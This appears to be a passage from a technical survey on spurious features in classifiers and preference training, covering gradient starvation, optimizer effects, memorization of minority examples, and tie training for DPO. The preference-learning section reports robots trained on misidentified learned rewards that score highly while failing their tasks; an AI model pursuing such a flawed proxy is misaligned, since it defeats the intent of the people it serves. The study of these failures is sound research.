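The vanishing slopes of logistic loss also affect how much a classifier learns about the intended feature. Suppose that feature is ±1 and always equals the label. If it is the only feature, its weight under exponential loss is ln(1 + t), or 6.9 at t = 1,000. If there is also a spurious feature that is three times as large and always agrees with the label, the intended weight is ln(1 + 10t)/10, or only 0.92 at t = 1,000. The spurious feature makes the examples' margins large, which leaves little gradient to raise the intended weight.

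Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They studied a class in which every example has one feature and only some also have another, and showed that the common feature slows the learning of the rare one. The slowdown can be large even in a linear model. Suppose 10% of the examples have both features, each with value 1, and the rest have only the common one. When the common feature's weight reaches 10, the rare feature's weight is 0.71. Without the common feature, it would have reached about 7.7 in the same time.

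Under the more general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in wide networks trained with logistic loss and a penalty on the weights, when two features differ in strength and some examples contain both. With squared error, gradient descent learns uncorrelated directions in the data separately, so they don't starve each other. With logistic loss, these directions interact because the slope of the loss on each example depends on its total margin.

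In the paper's main illustration, a small neural network separates two curved groups of points. When a straight line can't quite separate them, the network uses both coordinates and learns a curved boundary. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line separates them by a narrow margin, the network ignores the vertical coordinate almost entirely. Training for longer, penalizing the weights and switching from gradient descent to Adam all failed to restore the curved boundary.

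Starvation can also help when the strong feature is the intended one, because it keeps the classifier from learning weaker features that would not generalize to new data.

### Faster optimizers on the four points

Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so the steps stay large when the gradient is small. Sign descent is a simplified form of Adam. On the four-point data, with B = 1 and exponential loss, it raises both weights together until the spurious weight reaches its limit, ln(p/(1 − p))/2. The spurious weight then hovers around that limit while the intended weight keeps rising by a full step each time.

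Under sign descent, the intended weight grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its logarithm. With p = 0.99 and a step size of 0.001, sign descent brings the ratio of the weights down to 0.2 after about 11,500 steps, while gradient descent with the same step size needs about 490 million steps. Early on, however, sign descent relies on the spurious feature slightly more than gradient descent does, because its two weights start out equal.

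Adam adds a small constant to the denominator of its steps, by default 10⁻⁸ in PyTorch. Once the gradients are smaller than this constant, Adam's steps shrink like those of gradient descent. On the four points, this happens when the intended weight is about 17. By then, the ratio has already fallen to about 0.14 at p = 0.99.

For separable data in general, *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* calculates how long Adam with a small constant ε stays close to the classifier whose largest weight is smallest, which it would reach without the constant. If the step size falls in proportion to 1/√(number of steps), Adam's steps start to resemble those of gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to the square of log(1/ε). But if the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier differs from the first classifier, Adam needs a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε to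 move well past the first toward the Euclidean one. If the step size falls in proportion to 1/(number of steps), that number grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

On the four points, both classifiers ignore the spurious feature, so Adam's speed is a clear advantage. In data with a geometric skew, such as the earlier example with majority points at (1, 2), both classifiers use the spurious feature, and faster convergence doesn't change that.

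### Adam and Muon in neural networks

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares Adam with SGD, which is gradient descent on random batches of examples. In one test, a small network had to tell zeros from ones and twos, with a coloured patch in the corner of each image that matched the class during training. With the colours swapped at test time, accuracy was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD.

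They also measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature a model handles worst.

| Task | Spurious feature | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars or trucks, with a digit above | The digit | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Land birds or water birds | The background | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Blond hair or not | The person's gender | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| How two sentences relate | Negation words | 54.4% | 67.2% |
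| Toxic comments or not | Mentions of demographic groups | 43.7% | 69.6% |

The differences for birds and hair are within the variation between runs. The gap for toxic comments is large, but SGD did worse on average across the groups in that dataset (73.0% against 83.7%), so part of the gap may come from poorer training overall. Poorer training explains less of the gap for sentence pairs, where the averages were closer (80.2% and 81.8%).

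In the task with cars and trucks, the digit agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. Vasudeva and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of each network on balanced data, which raised worst-group accuracy to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. So both networks had learned a good deal about the vehicles, but their original last layers used little of it. At 99% agreement, worst-group accuracy before retraining was close to zero with either optimizer.

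In another experiment, on artificial data with binary features, networks trained with SGD and Adam both learned the spurious feature early. The SGD network kept it while gradually learning some of the intended feature, whereas the Adam network soon lost most of the spurious feature and learned the intended one. The four-point model reproduces only part of this, because its spurious weight never falls under gradient descent and stays near its limit under sign descent.

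SGD can do better than Adam. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits with one added pixel whose position revealed the label. Throughout training, they tested each network on digits without the pixel and recorded its best accuracy. When the pixel was faint, SGD beat both Adam and Muon, an optimizer that equalizes the size of its updates across the directions of a weight matrix. As the pixel got brighter, Muon overtook SGD.

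The linear model offers a possible explanation. In the first step on the four points, gradient descent makes the spurious feature's contribution to the score (2p − 1)B² times that of the intended feature, while sign descent makes it B times as large. At p = 0.99, these ratios are 0.09 for gradient descent and 0.3 for sign descent when B = 0.3, and 8.8 and 3 when B = 3. Gradient descent is therefore the better choice when the spurious feature is small, and sign descent when it is large.

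## How irrelevant features let a classifier memorize the exceptions

On the four-point data, a classifier can get the minority examples right only by relying more on the intended feature than on the spurious one. Real inputs also contain many features unrelated to either, such as the exact pattern of leaves behind a bird. None of these is useful alone, but a classifier can combine thousands of them to recognize individual training examples. It can then use the spurious feature for the majority examples and memorize the minority ones, which are the exceptions.

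### Ten exceptions in a million examples

Puli and colleagues analyze a simple model of this, which adds noise features to the four-point data with a spurious feature of size B. The noise features are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 training examples are exceptions, there are 10,000 noise features, and B = 10. If a classifier uses only the intended feature, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1 has length 1.

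A much shorter vector also works. It gives the intended feature no weight and the spurious feature a weight of 0.15, which adds 1.5 to the margin of every majority example and subtracts 1.5 from the margin of every exception. Its noise weights are 0.00028 times the sum of the ten exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by that exception's label.

This sum includes the noise vector of each of the ten exceptions. The product of an exception's noise vector with itself is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1, so it is about 10,000, which adds 2.8 to the exception's margin. Any other example's noise vector is unrelated to the ten in the sum. Its product with each of them is a sum of 10,000 terms that are as often negative as positive, so the terms mostly cancel and leave about √10,000 = 100, positive or negative. Ten such products typically add up to about 316, which changes the margin by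 only 0.09.

| Example | Spurious feature adds | Noise features add | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, in training | +1.5 | About 0.09 either way, and about −0.43 in the worst of a million | Above 1 |
| Exception, in training | −1.5 | About +2.8 | About 1.3 |
| Exception, new | −1.5 | About 0.09 either way | About −1.5 |

With d noise features, the noise weights add a margin of order d to the memorized examples and change the margins of the others by only order √d. The squared length of the whole weight vector is about 0.03, compared with 1 for a weight vector that uses only the intended feature.

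The maximum-margin classifier is at least as short as this vector, which limits how much it can use the intended feature. Its weights are a sum of positive multiples of the support vectors, with signs reversed for negative labels. After the sign reversal, the intended feature is 1 in every support vector, so the intended weight equals the sum of the multipliers. This sum also equals the squared length of the weights, because every support vector has a margin of exactly 1. The intended weight therefore equals the squared length, which is at most 0.03. Noise nearly cancels when averaged over the majority, so the spurious feature has to add at least 0.95 to the margin of each majority example. The classifier gets nearly every new exception wrong, although the intended feature predicts every label.

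There are about 100 times as many examples as features here, but the classifier can still memorize the exceptions because there are only ten. Adding majority examples matters only because it slightly increases the largest accidental disturbance among them. With k exceptions, the squared length of the constructed vector is roughly 1/B² + 4k/d. When B is well above 1 and d is well above 4k, memorizing is therefore advantageous and the noise creates a geometric skew.

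Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, compared training with and without such noise. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of their training examples, and they made it five times as large so the classifier would learn it faster. Without noise, the classifier first learned the spurious feature, then shifted to the intended one to fit the minority, and did well on new minority examples. With noise, it again learned the spurious feature first, but then memorized the minority instead of shifting to the intended feature. They also prove a version of this for linear models with a vanishing penalty on the weights. As the dataset grows, the classifier relies on the intended feature alone if there is no noise. If there are enough noise features and the spurious feature is large enough, its predictions on new examples follow the spurious feature instead.

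### When the intended feature is noisy

The idea that classifiers memorize exceptions because it is easy goes back to *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). Overparameterized models have more than enough parameters to fit every training example. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to tell whether celebrities in photographs were blond, with gender as the spurious feature. They gave smaller groups more weight in the loss so that all groups counted equally. The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The largest networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in testing, even though their average accuracy was better.

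Memorization of the exceptions can be analyzed in a linear model with one intended feature, one spurious feature and N noise features. The intended feature is the label (+1 or −1) plus Gaussian noise. The spurious feature is also +1 or −1 plus noise, but much less of it. Each noise feature shrinks as N grows, so the squared length of an example's noise vector stays near a constant, σ². Adding noise features therefore makes the noise vectors of different examples more nearly perpendicular but not longer.

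The length of a classifier's weight vector depends on how many examples it has to memorize. A classifier that uses the spurious feature gets the majority right and has to memorize only the minority. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the weight vector of such a classifier can have a squared length of at most a constant plus another constant times n_min/σ², where n_min is the number of minority examples. A classifier that uses the intended feature has to memorize the examples in every group for which noise has made that feature misleading. If the noise in the intended feature has variance 1, its sign is wrong for 16% of examples. The squared length is then at least a constant times n/σ², where n is the total number of examples. When the minority is small enough, using the spurious feature gives the shorter vector.

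Their Theorem 1 states when the maximum-margin classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, with high probability. Its conditions are strict:

- The majority is at least 2,000 times as large as the minority, which has at least 100 examples.
- The noise in the intended feature has a variance of at least 1.
- The noise in the spurious feature has a variance of at most 1/(16 log(100·n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples. With 200,000 of them, its standard deviation can be at most about 0.06.
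- σ² is at most n_maj/600², so memorizing an example is not too cheap.
- N is large enough.

Without noise features, a classifier trained with equal weight on each group has a worst-group error below one quarter. That part of the theorem assumes unlimited data, a majority exactly 2,000 times as large as the minority, and no noise in the spurious feature.

The effect also appears with less extreme data. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, a majority share of 90%, and random nonlinear features in place of explicit noise, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at around 55%. Larger models were no longer worse when Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size or replaced the spurious features with pure noise. Both results fit the explanation, because either change removes the advantage of memorizing only the minority.

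The amount a classifier must memorize also explains why giving the minority more weight in the loss did not help large models. On separable data, reweighting or copying examples does not change the maximum-margin classifier. Deleting majority examples does change it, because a classifier that relies on the intended feature then has fewer majority examples to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues deleted photographs at random until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of the celebrity data. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the smallest network trained on all the data. Fazla and Hashemi select examples without knowing the groups, and report that training on a chosen 10% of the bird photographs raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points over ordinary training.

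In this linear model, however, the spurious feature helps predict the label when the intended feature is noisy, so even an ideal predictor for the training distribution would use both. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a classifier would fail when the intended feature is fully predictive.

### Fewer parameters than examples

Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues covers that case, using the data model from the worked example. Let n be the number of examples, k the number of exceptions and d the total number of features. For large enough n, the theorem requires that

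k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n) and B > C₂·√(d/k),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. With probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the spurious feature then contributes more to the maximum-margin classifier's score than the intended feature does.

The condition on d limits how much the memorized noise changes the scores of majority examples. The condition on B ensures that using the spurious feature takes a smaller squared weight norm, about 1/B², than memorizing the exceptions, which takes about 4k/d. When both conditions hold, the classifier gets at most half of all new exceptions right, because the two main features together push a new exception's score toward the wrong label and the noise is equally likely to push it either way.

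Neither condition requires overparameterization, that is, more features than examples. In a corollary, d = τn for some τ below 1, and the result still holds if k is less than both n/10 and τn/(C₁ log(3n)). The number of features has to be large relative to the number of exceptions, which can be small.

The constants in the proof are far from practical, though. C₁ is above 5 million, so when there are fewer features than examples, the theorem needs more than 100 million examples to cover even one exception. The worked example shows the same failure with 1,000 noise features per exception.

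Puli and colleagues also ran a simulation with 1,000 training examples, 300 features and B = 10. The spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test. The linear classifier got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples, even after 50,000 passes through the data. It correctly classified about 90% of new majority examples and about 30% of new exceptions. A classifier that relied more on the intended feature than on the spurious one would have got at least half of each group right, so this one had used the spurious feature and memorized the training exceptions.

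But the theorem doesn't explain this result. With about 100 exceptions and 300 features, 4k/d is about 1.3, so the vector that memorizes the exceptions is longer than the one that uses only the intended feature. A standard large-sample calculation for Gaussian noise shows that even the best combination of the spurious and noise features has a margin of only about 0.1 per unit of weight length, compared with 1 for the intended feature. The exact maximum-margin classifier would therefore rely almost entirely on the intended feature and pass the test.

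The optimizer is one possible explanation. In a follow-up with a penalty on the weights, Puli and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Adam tends toward classifiers whose largest weight is small, and spreading weight over 300 noise features makes the largest weight no bigger than putting it all on one does. If they used a similar optimizer in the main simulation, memorization would have been much easier than the Euclidean calculation suggests. In the follow-up, which had 800 features, the penalty raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and stronger penalties lowered it below its level without a penalty.

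### When every separating rule fails

These theorems concern the maximum-margin classifier, so a different learning rule might avoid the failure. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) describes a setting in which every rule that separates the training data with a large enough margin has this failure.

The training examples come from two environments, such as two hospitals. Each example is the label times (μ_c + θμ_s), plus Gaussian noise in every coordinate. The vectors μ_c and μ_s are the intended and spurious directions. They are perpendicular to each other but otherwise random, and there are many more coordinates than examples. θ sets how strongly the spurious direction is correlated with the label. It is 1 in the first environment and takes another value, such as 0, in the second. The test uses whichever θ between −1 and 1 is worst for the classifier.

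The theorem fixes a margin γ, measured relative to the length of the weights and the typical length of an example. For any γ up to 1/(4√n), there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of coordinates for which, with probability at least 99%, every rule that separates the training data with margin γ has a worst-case error of at least one half. This holds even if the rule is found using unlimited computing power and a label for each example's environment.

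Yet in the same setting, a classifier with weights μ_c does not use the spurious direction, and its worst-case error can be as small as desired. If that error is small enough, the classifier also separates the training data with probability above 99%. Anyone who knew μ_c could write this classifier down. Wald and colleagues call it impossible to learn because no procedure that uses only the training examples can reliably distinguish it from the other classifiers that separate them with a similar or larger margin.

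The proof has two steps. The first considers the part of the weights perpendicular to all the training examples. The data contain no information about where μ_c and μ_s point in that space, so the direction of this part is effectively random relative to them. With so many dimensions, it is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to both and therefore has almost no effect on predictions.

The rest of the weights must be a sum of training examples, each with its own multiplier. Each example from the first environment adds some of μ_s and μ_c to the sum, plus its own noise. Because both signals are weak compared with the noise, an example's margin depends mostly on its own multiplier. A margin of γ on all n₁ examples from the first environment therefore requires their multipliers to add up to an amount proportional to n₁γ, which adds a large amount of μ_s to the weights. Making some of these multipliers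 negative could cancel μ_s, but those examples would then lose their margin.

The argument depends on the required margin. Suppose θ = 0 in the second environment. If the learner multiplies each example from that environment by its label and averages the results, it gets μ_c plus a little noise, with almost none of μ_s. With enough coordinates, this average can classify all the training examples correctly, including those from the first environment. But its margin on those examples is far below γ, and the theorem only rules out fitting every example with a margin of γ. Wald and colleagues also prove that a two-stage method without this margin requirement can find a nearly invariant classifier.

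In a simulation with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, five existing methods that encourage invariance beat ordinary training when there were few coordinates. As the number of coordinates grew, all five came to fit every training example, and their worst-case accuracy fell toward that of ordinary training.

The three theorems make different assumptions:

| | Sagawa and colleagues | Puli and colleagues | Wald and colleagues |
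|---|---|---|---|
| Is the intended feature fully predictive? | No, its sign is wrong for at least 16% of examples | Yes | Almost, its error can be made as small as desired |
| Features (d) compared with examples (n) | d much larger than n | d can be smaller than n, but must be much larger than the number of exceptions | d much larger than n, at least of order n² |
| Scale of the spurious feature | Same average size as the intended feature, but much less noisy | B times as large, with B above a constant times √(d/k) | Stronger than the intended signal, by a factor that can grow as γ shrinks |
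| Learners covered | Maximum-margin classifiers, including the limit of logistic regression with any weighting of the groups | Maximum-margin classifiers | Every rule that separates the data with margin γ |

The failure in Puli and colleagues' setting comes from which weights the learning rule selects, so a different rule can avoid it. With fewer features than examples, least squares fit to the labels would find the intended weights, because no other weights give every example a margin of exactly 1. In Wald and colleagues' setting, any learning rule that separates the data with margin γ still fails.

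## Spurious weights in preference training

A choice between two responses is a label on the difference between their feature vectors, so a reward learned from choices can fail in the same ways as a classifier. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of such failures in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they fitted a neural network reward to 52,326 pairwise preferences and then trained a robot to maximize it.

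| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new preferences | Success of robots trained on the learned reward | Success of robots trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were higher for the failing robots than for the successful ones, so poor reinforcement learning did not cause the failures. In the feeding task, the reward depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. In most training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the two measures agree. The reward therefore kept rising as the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, performance improved almost linearly as Tien and colleagues removed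 features that did not affect the true reward, such as joint angles.

### DPO in linear form

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on choices without fitting a separate reward model. It compares the model being trained with a reference policy, usually the same model before preference training, and treats

β × log(probability under the new policy / probability under the reference policy)

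as the reward of a response. The constant β controls how closely the new policy stays to the reference.

Suppose the policy is log-linear, which means that the probability of a response is proportional to exp(w·x), where x holds the features of the prompt and response. If the reference policy has the same form with weights w_ref, the reward is β(w − w_ref)·x plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Write u = w − w_ref for the change in the weights and δ for the winner's features minus the loser's. The loss on one choice is then

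−log σ(β u·δ).

This is logistic regression on feature differences, with margin β u·δ. An ordinary reward model has the same loss with β = 1 and w_ref = 0, so the results below apply to both methods.

### Two routes to a spurious weight

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, use this form to find the weights that DPO reaches with unlimited data. Logistic regression has no general closed-form solution, so they assume that margins stay small. The slope of the loss on an example with margin z is then approximately ½ − z/4. The error of this approximation is below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. Setting the average gradient to zero gives

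Σu = (2/β)μ,

where μ is the average of δ and Σ is the average of δδᵀ.

Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that Σ has full rank. It identifies two conditions, either of which "generically" makes the change in the spurious weights nonzero:

- Mean bias: winners have more (or less) of a spurious feature than losers on average.
- Leakage: differences in the spurious features correlate with differences in the intended ones.

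The case of one intended and one spurious feature shows how the two interact. Scale both differences to a mean square of 1, and let r be the average of their product, which is close to their correlation when the means are small. Let m be the winner's average advantage in the intended feature and s its average advantage in the spurious one. Solving the two equations gives

spurious weight = (2/β)(s − r·m)/(1 − r²).

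The intended weight has the same form with m and s exchanged. The next table uses m = 0.1 and r = 0.8 and omits the factor 1/β.

| Average spurious advantage s | Intended weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 0 | 0.56 | −0.44 |

Suppose the spurious feature is length. If winners are better by 0.1 on average, and length correlates with quality at r = 0.8, we would expect winners to be longer by 0.08 even if nobody cares about length. A larger length gap suggests that length itself helps a response win, so the learner gives it a positive weight, while a smaller gap suggests that length counts against a response, so the weight is negative.

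In the formula, mean bias contributes s/(1 − r²) and leakage contributes −r·m/(1 − r²). Moya and colleagues describe leakage as weight that belongs to the intended features but ends up on the spurious ones. But when r and m are positive, the leakage term is negative, so leakage alone makes the learner penalize the spurious feature. The two effects cancel when s = r·m.

### Loss at deployment

A spurious weight does harm when the spurious differences change. Moya and colleagues split the loss at deployment into two terms. Let J be the average log-likelihood of choices at deployment, so higher is better. Then

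J(best weights for deployment) − J(learned weights)

is the sum of

- a shift term, J(best weights for deployment) − J(weights from unlimited training data), and
- an estimation term, J(weights from unlimited training data) − J(learned weights).

The paper's Theorem 5.3 bounds the estimation term. Except for a part due to a penalty on the weights, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training pairs. The shift term does not depend on n, so more data from the training distribution cannot reduce it.

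If the average intended difference stays the same, J changes between training and deployment by approximately β/2 times the spurious weight times the change in the average spurious difference. In the first row of the table, the average margin in training is 0.11 × 0.1 + 0.11 × 0.1, or about 0.022. If losers are longer by 0.1 at deployment, the two terms cancel and the average margin is zero. If winners and losers are equally long on average at deployment, the spurious weight has no systematic effect, but it still adds noise to the comparison.

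This split applies to any learner, even one that has learned the right weights, because the shift term can be zero. Whether a learner still relies on spurious features given unlimited data depends on whether the training distribution leads it to the wrong weights.

### When unlimited data is enough

Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) write in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post about the paper, that preference training makes AI systems care about every feature that correlates with true value in training, even with unlimited data and no mistaken preferences.

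There is an exception when people choose according to a Bradley-Terry model (the logistic choice rule) that depends only on the intended features, with weights w*, and the feature differences have full rank. With unlimited data, DPO then leaves the spurious weights at their reference values, however strong the correlation is, as long as it isn't perfect. Adding w*/β to the intended weights and leaving the spurious weights alone reproduces every choice probability exactly, so no other weights have a lower expected loss, and full rank makes this solution unique.

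The linear formula gives the same result when margins are small. The probability that the first response wins is then about ½ + w*·c/4, where c is the difference in the intended feature. Averaging over choices gives m = w*/2 and s = r·w*/2, so s = r·m and the spurious weight is zero. The relation s = r·m also holds for large margins if the feature differences are jointly Gaussian with mean zero before anyone picks a winner.

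The theorem allows for this exception through the word "generically", which a footnote defines as outside a set of problem instances of measure zero. If m, s and r were drawn independently from a continuous distribution, s would equal r·m with probability zero. But they are not independent when one choice rule produces them all, and a rule that depends only on the intended features makes s equal r·m. Moya and colleagues assume that preferences stay the same when only the spurious features change. Combined with a Bradley-Terry model, this assumption describes the exception.

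### How the experiments differ from the exception

Moya and colleagues say their theory depends only on the statistics of the feature differences and doesn't require a Bradley-Terry model. Their appendix describes several ways of generating data, most of which fall outside the exception.

| Experiment | What decides the winner | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, differences drawn directly | No choice rule; the average differences are arbitrary | Spurious features are informative given the intended ones |
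| Linear, choices use all features | Intended and spurious features | Annotators care about the spurious features |
| Linear, choices use intended features | Intended features | None, but the data and training are finite |
| Linear, spurious features reversed at test | Intended features | The length of the weight vector is limited to 1 |
| Reward model for five items | Intended features | A spurious feature is collinear with an intended one |
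| Small neural network | A hidden quality score | Intended features are noisy readings of quality |
| Llama choosing hotels | A hidden utility, and the better hotel always wins | Choices are deterministic |

In the first experiment, the feature differences between winner and loser are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance C, which implicitly defines a choice rule. The odds that the difference is δ rather than −δ are exp(2μᵀC⁻¹δ), so the rule is a Bradley-Terry model with weights 2C⁻¹μ. Unless the spurious entries of C⁻¹μ are zero, the simulated people choose partly by the spurious features, and DPO learns their rule correctly. The second experiment makes this dependence explicit. Under the paper's invariance assumption, these features would not count as spurious.

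The neural network data are a better example of lasting reliance on spurious features. Each of ten intended features is the hidden quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so their average measures quality to within about 0.3. Ten spurious features each correlate at about 0.9 with quality, and their average measures it to within about 0.15. Another spurious feature tracks quality even more closely. People choose by quality, but even an ideal predictor would rely more on the spurious features because they measure quality better, and more data from the same distribution wouldn't change that.

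When choices are deterministic, the better response always wins and the labels are separable, so the learned weights depend on when training stops and which separating weights the learning algorithm tends toward. In the hotel experiment, the model made one pass through 5,000 pairs in which the spurious attributes had a correlation of 0.99 with utility. That is enough to explain its strong reliance on those attributes after a short run, but it doesn't establish what would happen with unlimited data.

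A biased reference policy can also leave a spurious weight. If the reference favours long answers and people don't care about length, the exact optimum keeps the reference's weight on length, because DPO only adds to the reference weights. This doesn't explain the paper's linear results, which use a reference of zero, but the effect could matter for a language model that already has such preferences.

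The reward model for five items is an example of exact collinearity. It is trained on three kinds of comparison, and in one of them an intended feature with a true weight of 0.1 and a spurious feature both differ by 1. The data determine only the sum of their weights, so gradient descent from zero splits the 0.1 equally and gives each feature a weight of 0.05.

A limit on the length of the weights acts like a ridge penalty when the true weights are longer than the limit, so it can leave a positive spurious weight even with unlimited data. In the experiment with this limit, accuracy with the spurious features reversed levelled off just below chance. If the features are Gaussian with equal variances, the limit alone can't explain this, because it makes the spurious weights at most r times the intended ones, which would keep accuracy above 50%. The spurious features may have varied more than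 the intended ones.

One linear experiment closely matches the exception. Moya and colleagues generated 10,000 choices that depended only on the intended features, made the spurious features correlate with them, and trained for 15,000 steps. The spurious weights overshot the predicted size, then drifted downward, but were still larger than predicted at the end of training. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to margins that had grown too large for the linear approximation to hold.

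Stopping too early could produce the same pattern. With differences of unit variance, r = 0.5 and the paper's settings (β = 0.5 and a step size of 0.005), the small-margin equations predict that the spurious weight rises to 19% of the final intended weight around step 3,500, then falls to 5% by step 15,000 and eventually to zero. Sampling error also makes the measured length of the spurious weights positive even when their true values are zero. This experiment therefore doesn't show that the reliance would persist with unlimited data.

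### Ties as equations

To reduce spurious weights, Moya and colleagues add ties to the training data and pick the winner of each tie at random. They call this tie training. It uses the ordinary DPO loss, so only the data change.

A tie constrains the weights more than a strict choice does, because it requires equal scores and so restricts the weights to a plane rather than a half-space. In the coin example, the success labels allowed any weights with w_coin > |w_end|. If the designer equally values two outcomes that differ only in whether the agent reached the right end, the tie requires w_end = 0.

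Random labels enforce this equality because the loss is convex. Suppose the model gives the longer of two equally good responses a margin of 2. The loss is 0.13 if the longer response is labeled the winner and 2.13 if the shorter one is, for an average of 1.13. With a margin of zero, the loss is 0.69 either way. Training on ties therefore moves the spurious margin toward zero. It affects the intended weights only through their correlation with the spurious ones.

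For the two-feature example, let a be the share of strict choices in the training data, and let v be the mean square of the spurious difference in the ties, relative to the strict pairs. Ties change the spurious weight to

(2/β)(s − r·m)/(1 − r² + k), where k = (1 − a)v/a.

With 25% ties and v = 5, k is 0.25 × 5/0.75, or about 1.67. If r = 0, the spurious weight shrinks to 1/2.67 = 0.375 of its former value. The general formula in the paper,

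a·λ₀ / (a·λ₀ + (1 − a)σ²),

gives the same number. Here λ₀ is the variance of each spurious difference in the strict pairs and σ² is its variance in the ties.

The formula is an upper bound when the features are correlated. At r = 0.8, the spurious weight shrinks to 0.18 of its former value. In the first row of the earlier table, it falls from 0.11 to 0.02, while the intended weight rises from 0.11 to 0.18, close to the 0.20 it would have if the spurious feature were absent. For ties that vary more in some spurious directions than in others, the paper's theorem needs an extra assumption, which rules out ties that indirectly strengthen the push toward spurious weights through correlations among features.

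When s = r·m, the spurious weight is already zero in the limit of infinite data, so ties can't improve it, but they still help with finite data. When r = 0.99 and margins are small, adding the same 25% of ties to the strict pairs cuts the variance of the estimated spurious weight by a factor of about 85.

Developers may already have suitable pairs. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), the developers of the language model Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO training.

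### Results with ties

In linear models trained on 8,000 examples, the spurious weights shrank as the formula predicts for every share of ties from zero to one half. In another linear experiment, Moya and colleagues measured how far the intended weights were from those of a model without spurious features. Ties reduced this distance to about a fifth. Near-ties had a similar effect when the intended differences had a variance of 0.1 and the spurious differences had a variance of 5. Near-ties with larger intended differences are less useful because their random labels also weaken the intended weights.

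The small neural network received a fixed nonlinear mixture of the features, so it had no direct access to any of them. Without ties, its accuracy was about 25% when Moya and colleagues reversed the spurious correlations, and it stayed near that level as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. With 25% ties, accuracy after the reversal rose to about 70% when the training set was large, and accuracy on the original distribution did not fall. The network was still more accurate on pairs where the spurious features favoured the better response than on pairs where they favoured the worse one, but the gap shrank from about 70 percentage points to 45.

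For the language model experiment, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two hotels. A hotel's utility depended on its price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities. Seven other attributes, such as the street number, building age and lobby size, were correlated with utility in training. The researchers then tested the model with this correlation intact, removed and reversed.

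The two hotels in a tie had nearly equal utility. Ties made up 30% of the data in the runs that used them. In a strong tie, one hotel had the best possible spurious attributes and the other had the worst, in random order. In a weak tie, these attributes still followed utility, so they hardly differed between the two hotels.

| Training data | Correlation intact | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
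|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Weak ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Weak ties, with a 10% chance of a strong one | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| Weak ties, with a 25% chance of a strong one | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| Strong ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Weak ties gave most of the improvement when the correlation was removed and more than half of it when the correlation was reversed. Moya and colleagues suggest that the random labels and small differences in utility act as a weak regularizer. Random labels may also help by making choices between similar hotels less deterministic. Training with ties used more pairs, but strong and weak ties added the same number, so the amount of data can't explain the 10-point gap between them on the reversed test.

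In a separate set of runs, accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when ties made up half the data. The first 10% of ties accounted for 11.4 points of this gain. The experiments used a small model and synthetic preferences, so they don't show how much ties would reduce excessive length or flattery in a deployed system.

### Objections to tie training

A reader of the forum post objected that the method seemed like cheating because it only changes the dataset to weaken the spurious correlation. The authors agreed that it changes the dataset but said it does so in an especially easy way. Labeling the ties randomly breaks the link between winning and any feature that differs within them, so nobody has to name or measure the spurious features.

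An alternative to ties is to collect pairs in which the better response scores lower on a chosen spurious feature. According to the paper, each such pair has a stronger effect than a tie, but the designer has to know which feature to target. Adding too many can also make the model averse to the feature. In the two-feature formula, these pairs lower s, and the spurious weight is negative once s is below r·m. Ties do not cause this aversion because their pull disappears when the spurious weight reaches zero.

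Annotators could also try to decide which of two nearly equal responses is slightly better. The authors reply that this takes more work, and that spurious features are most likely to distort such close judgments. If annotators favor longer responses in these cases, the extra data would increase the weight on length.

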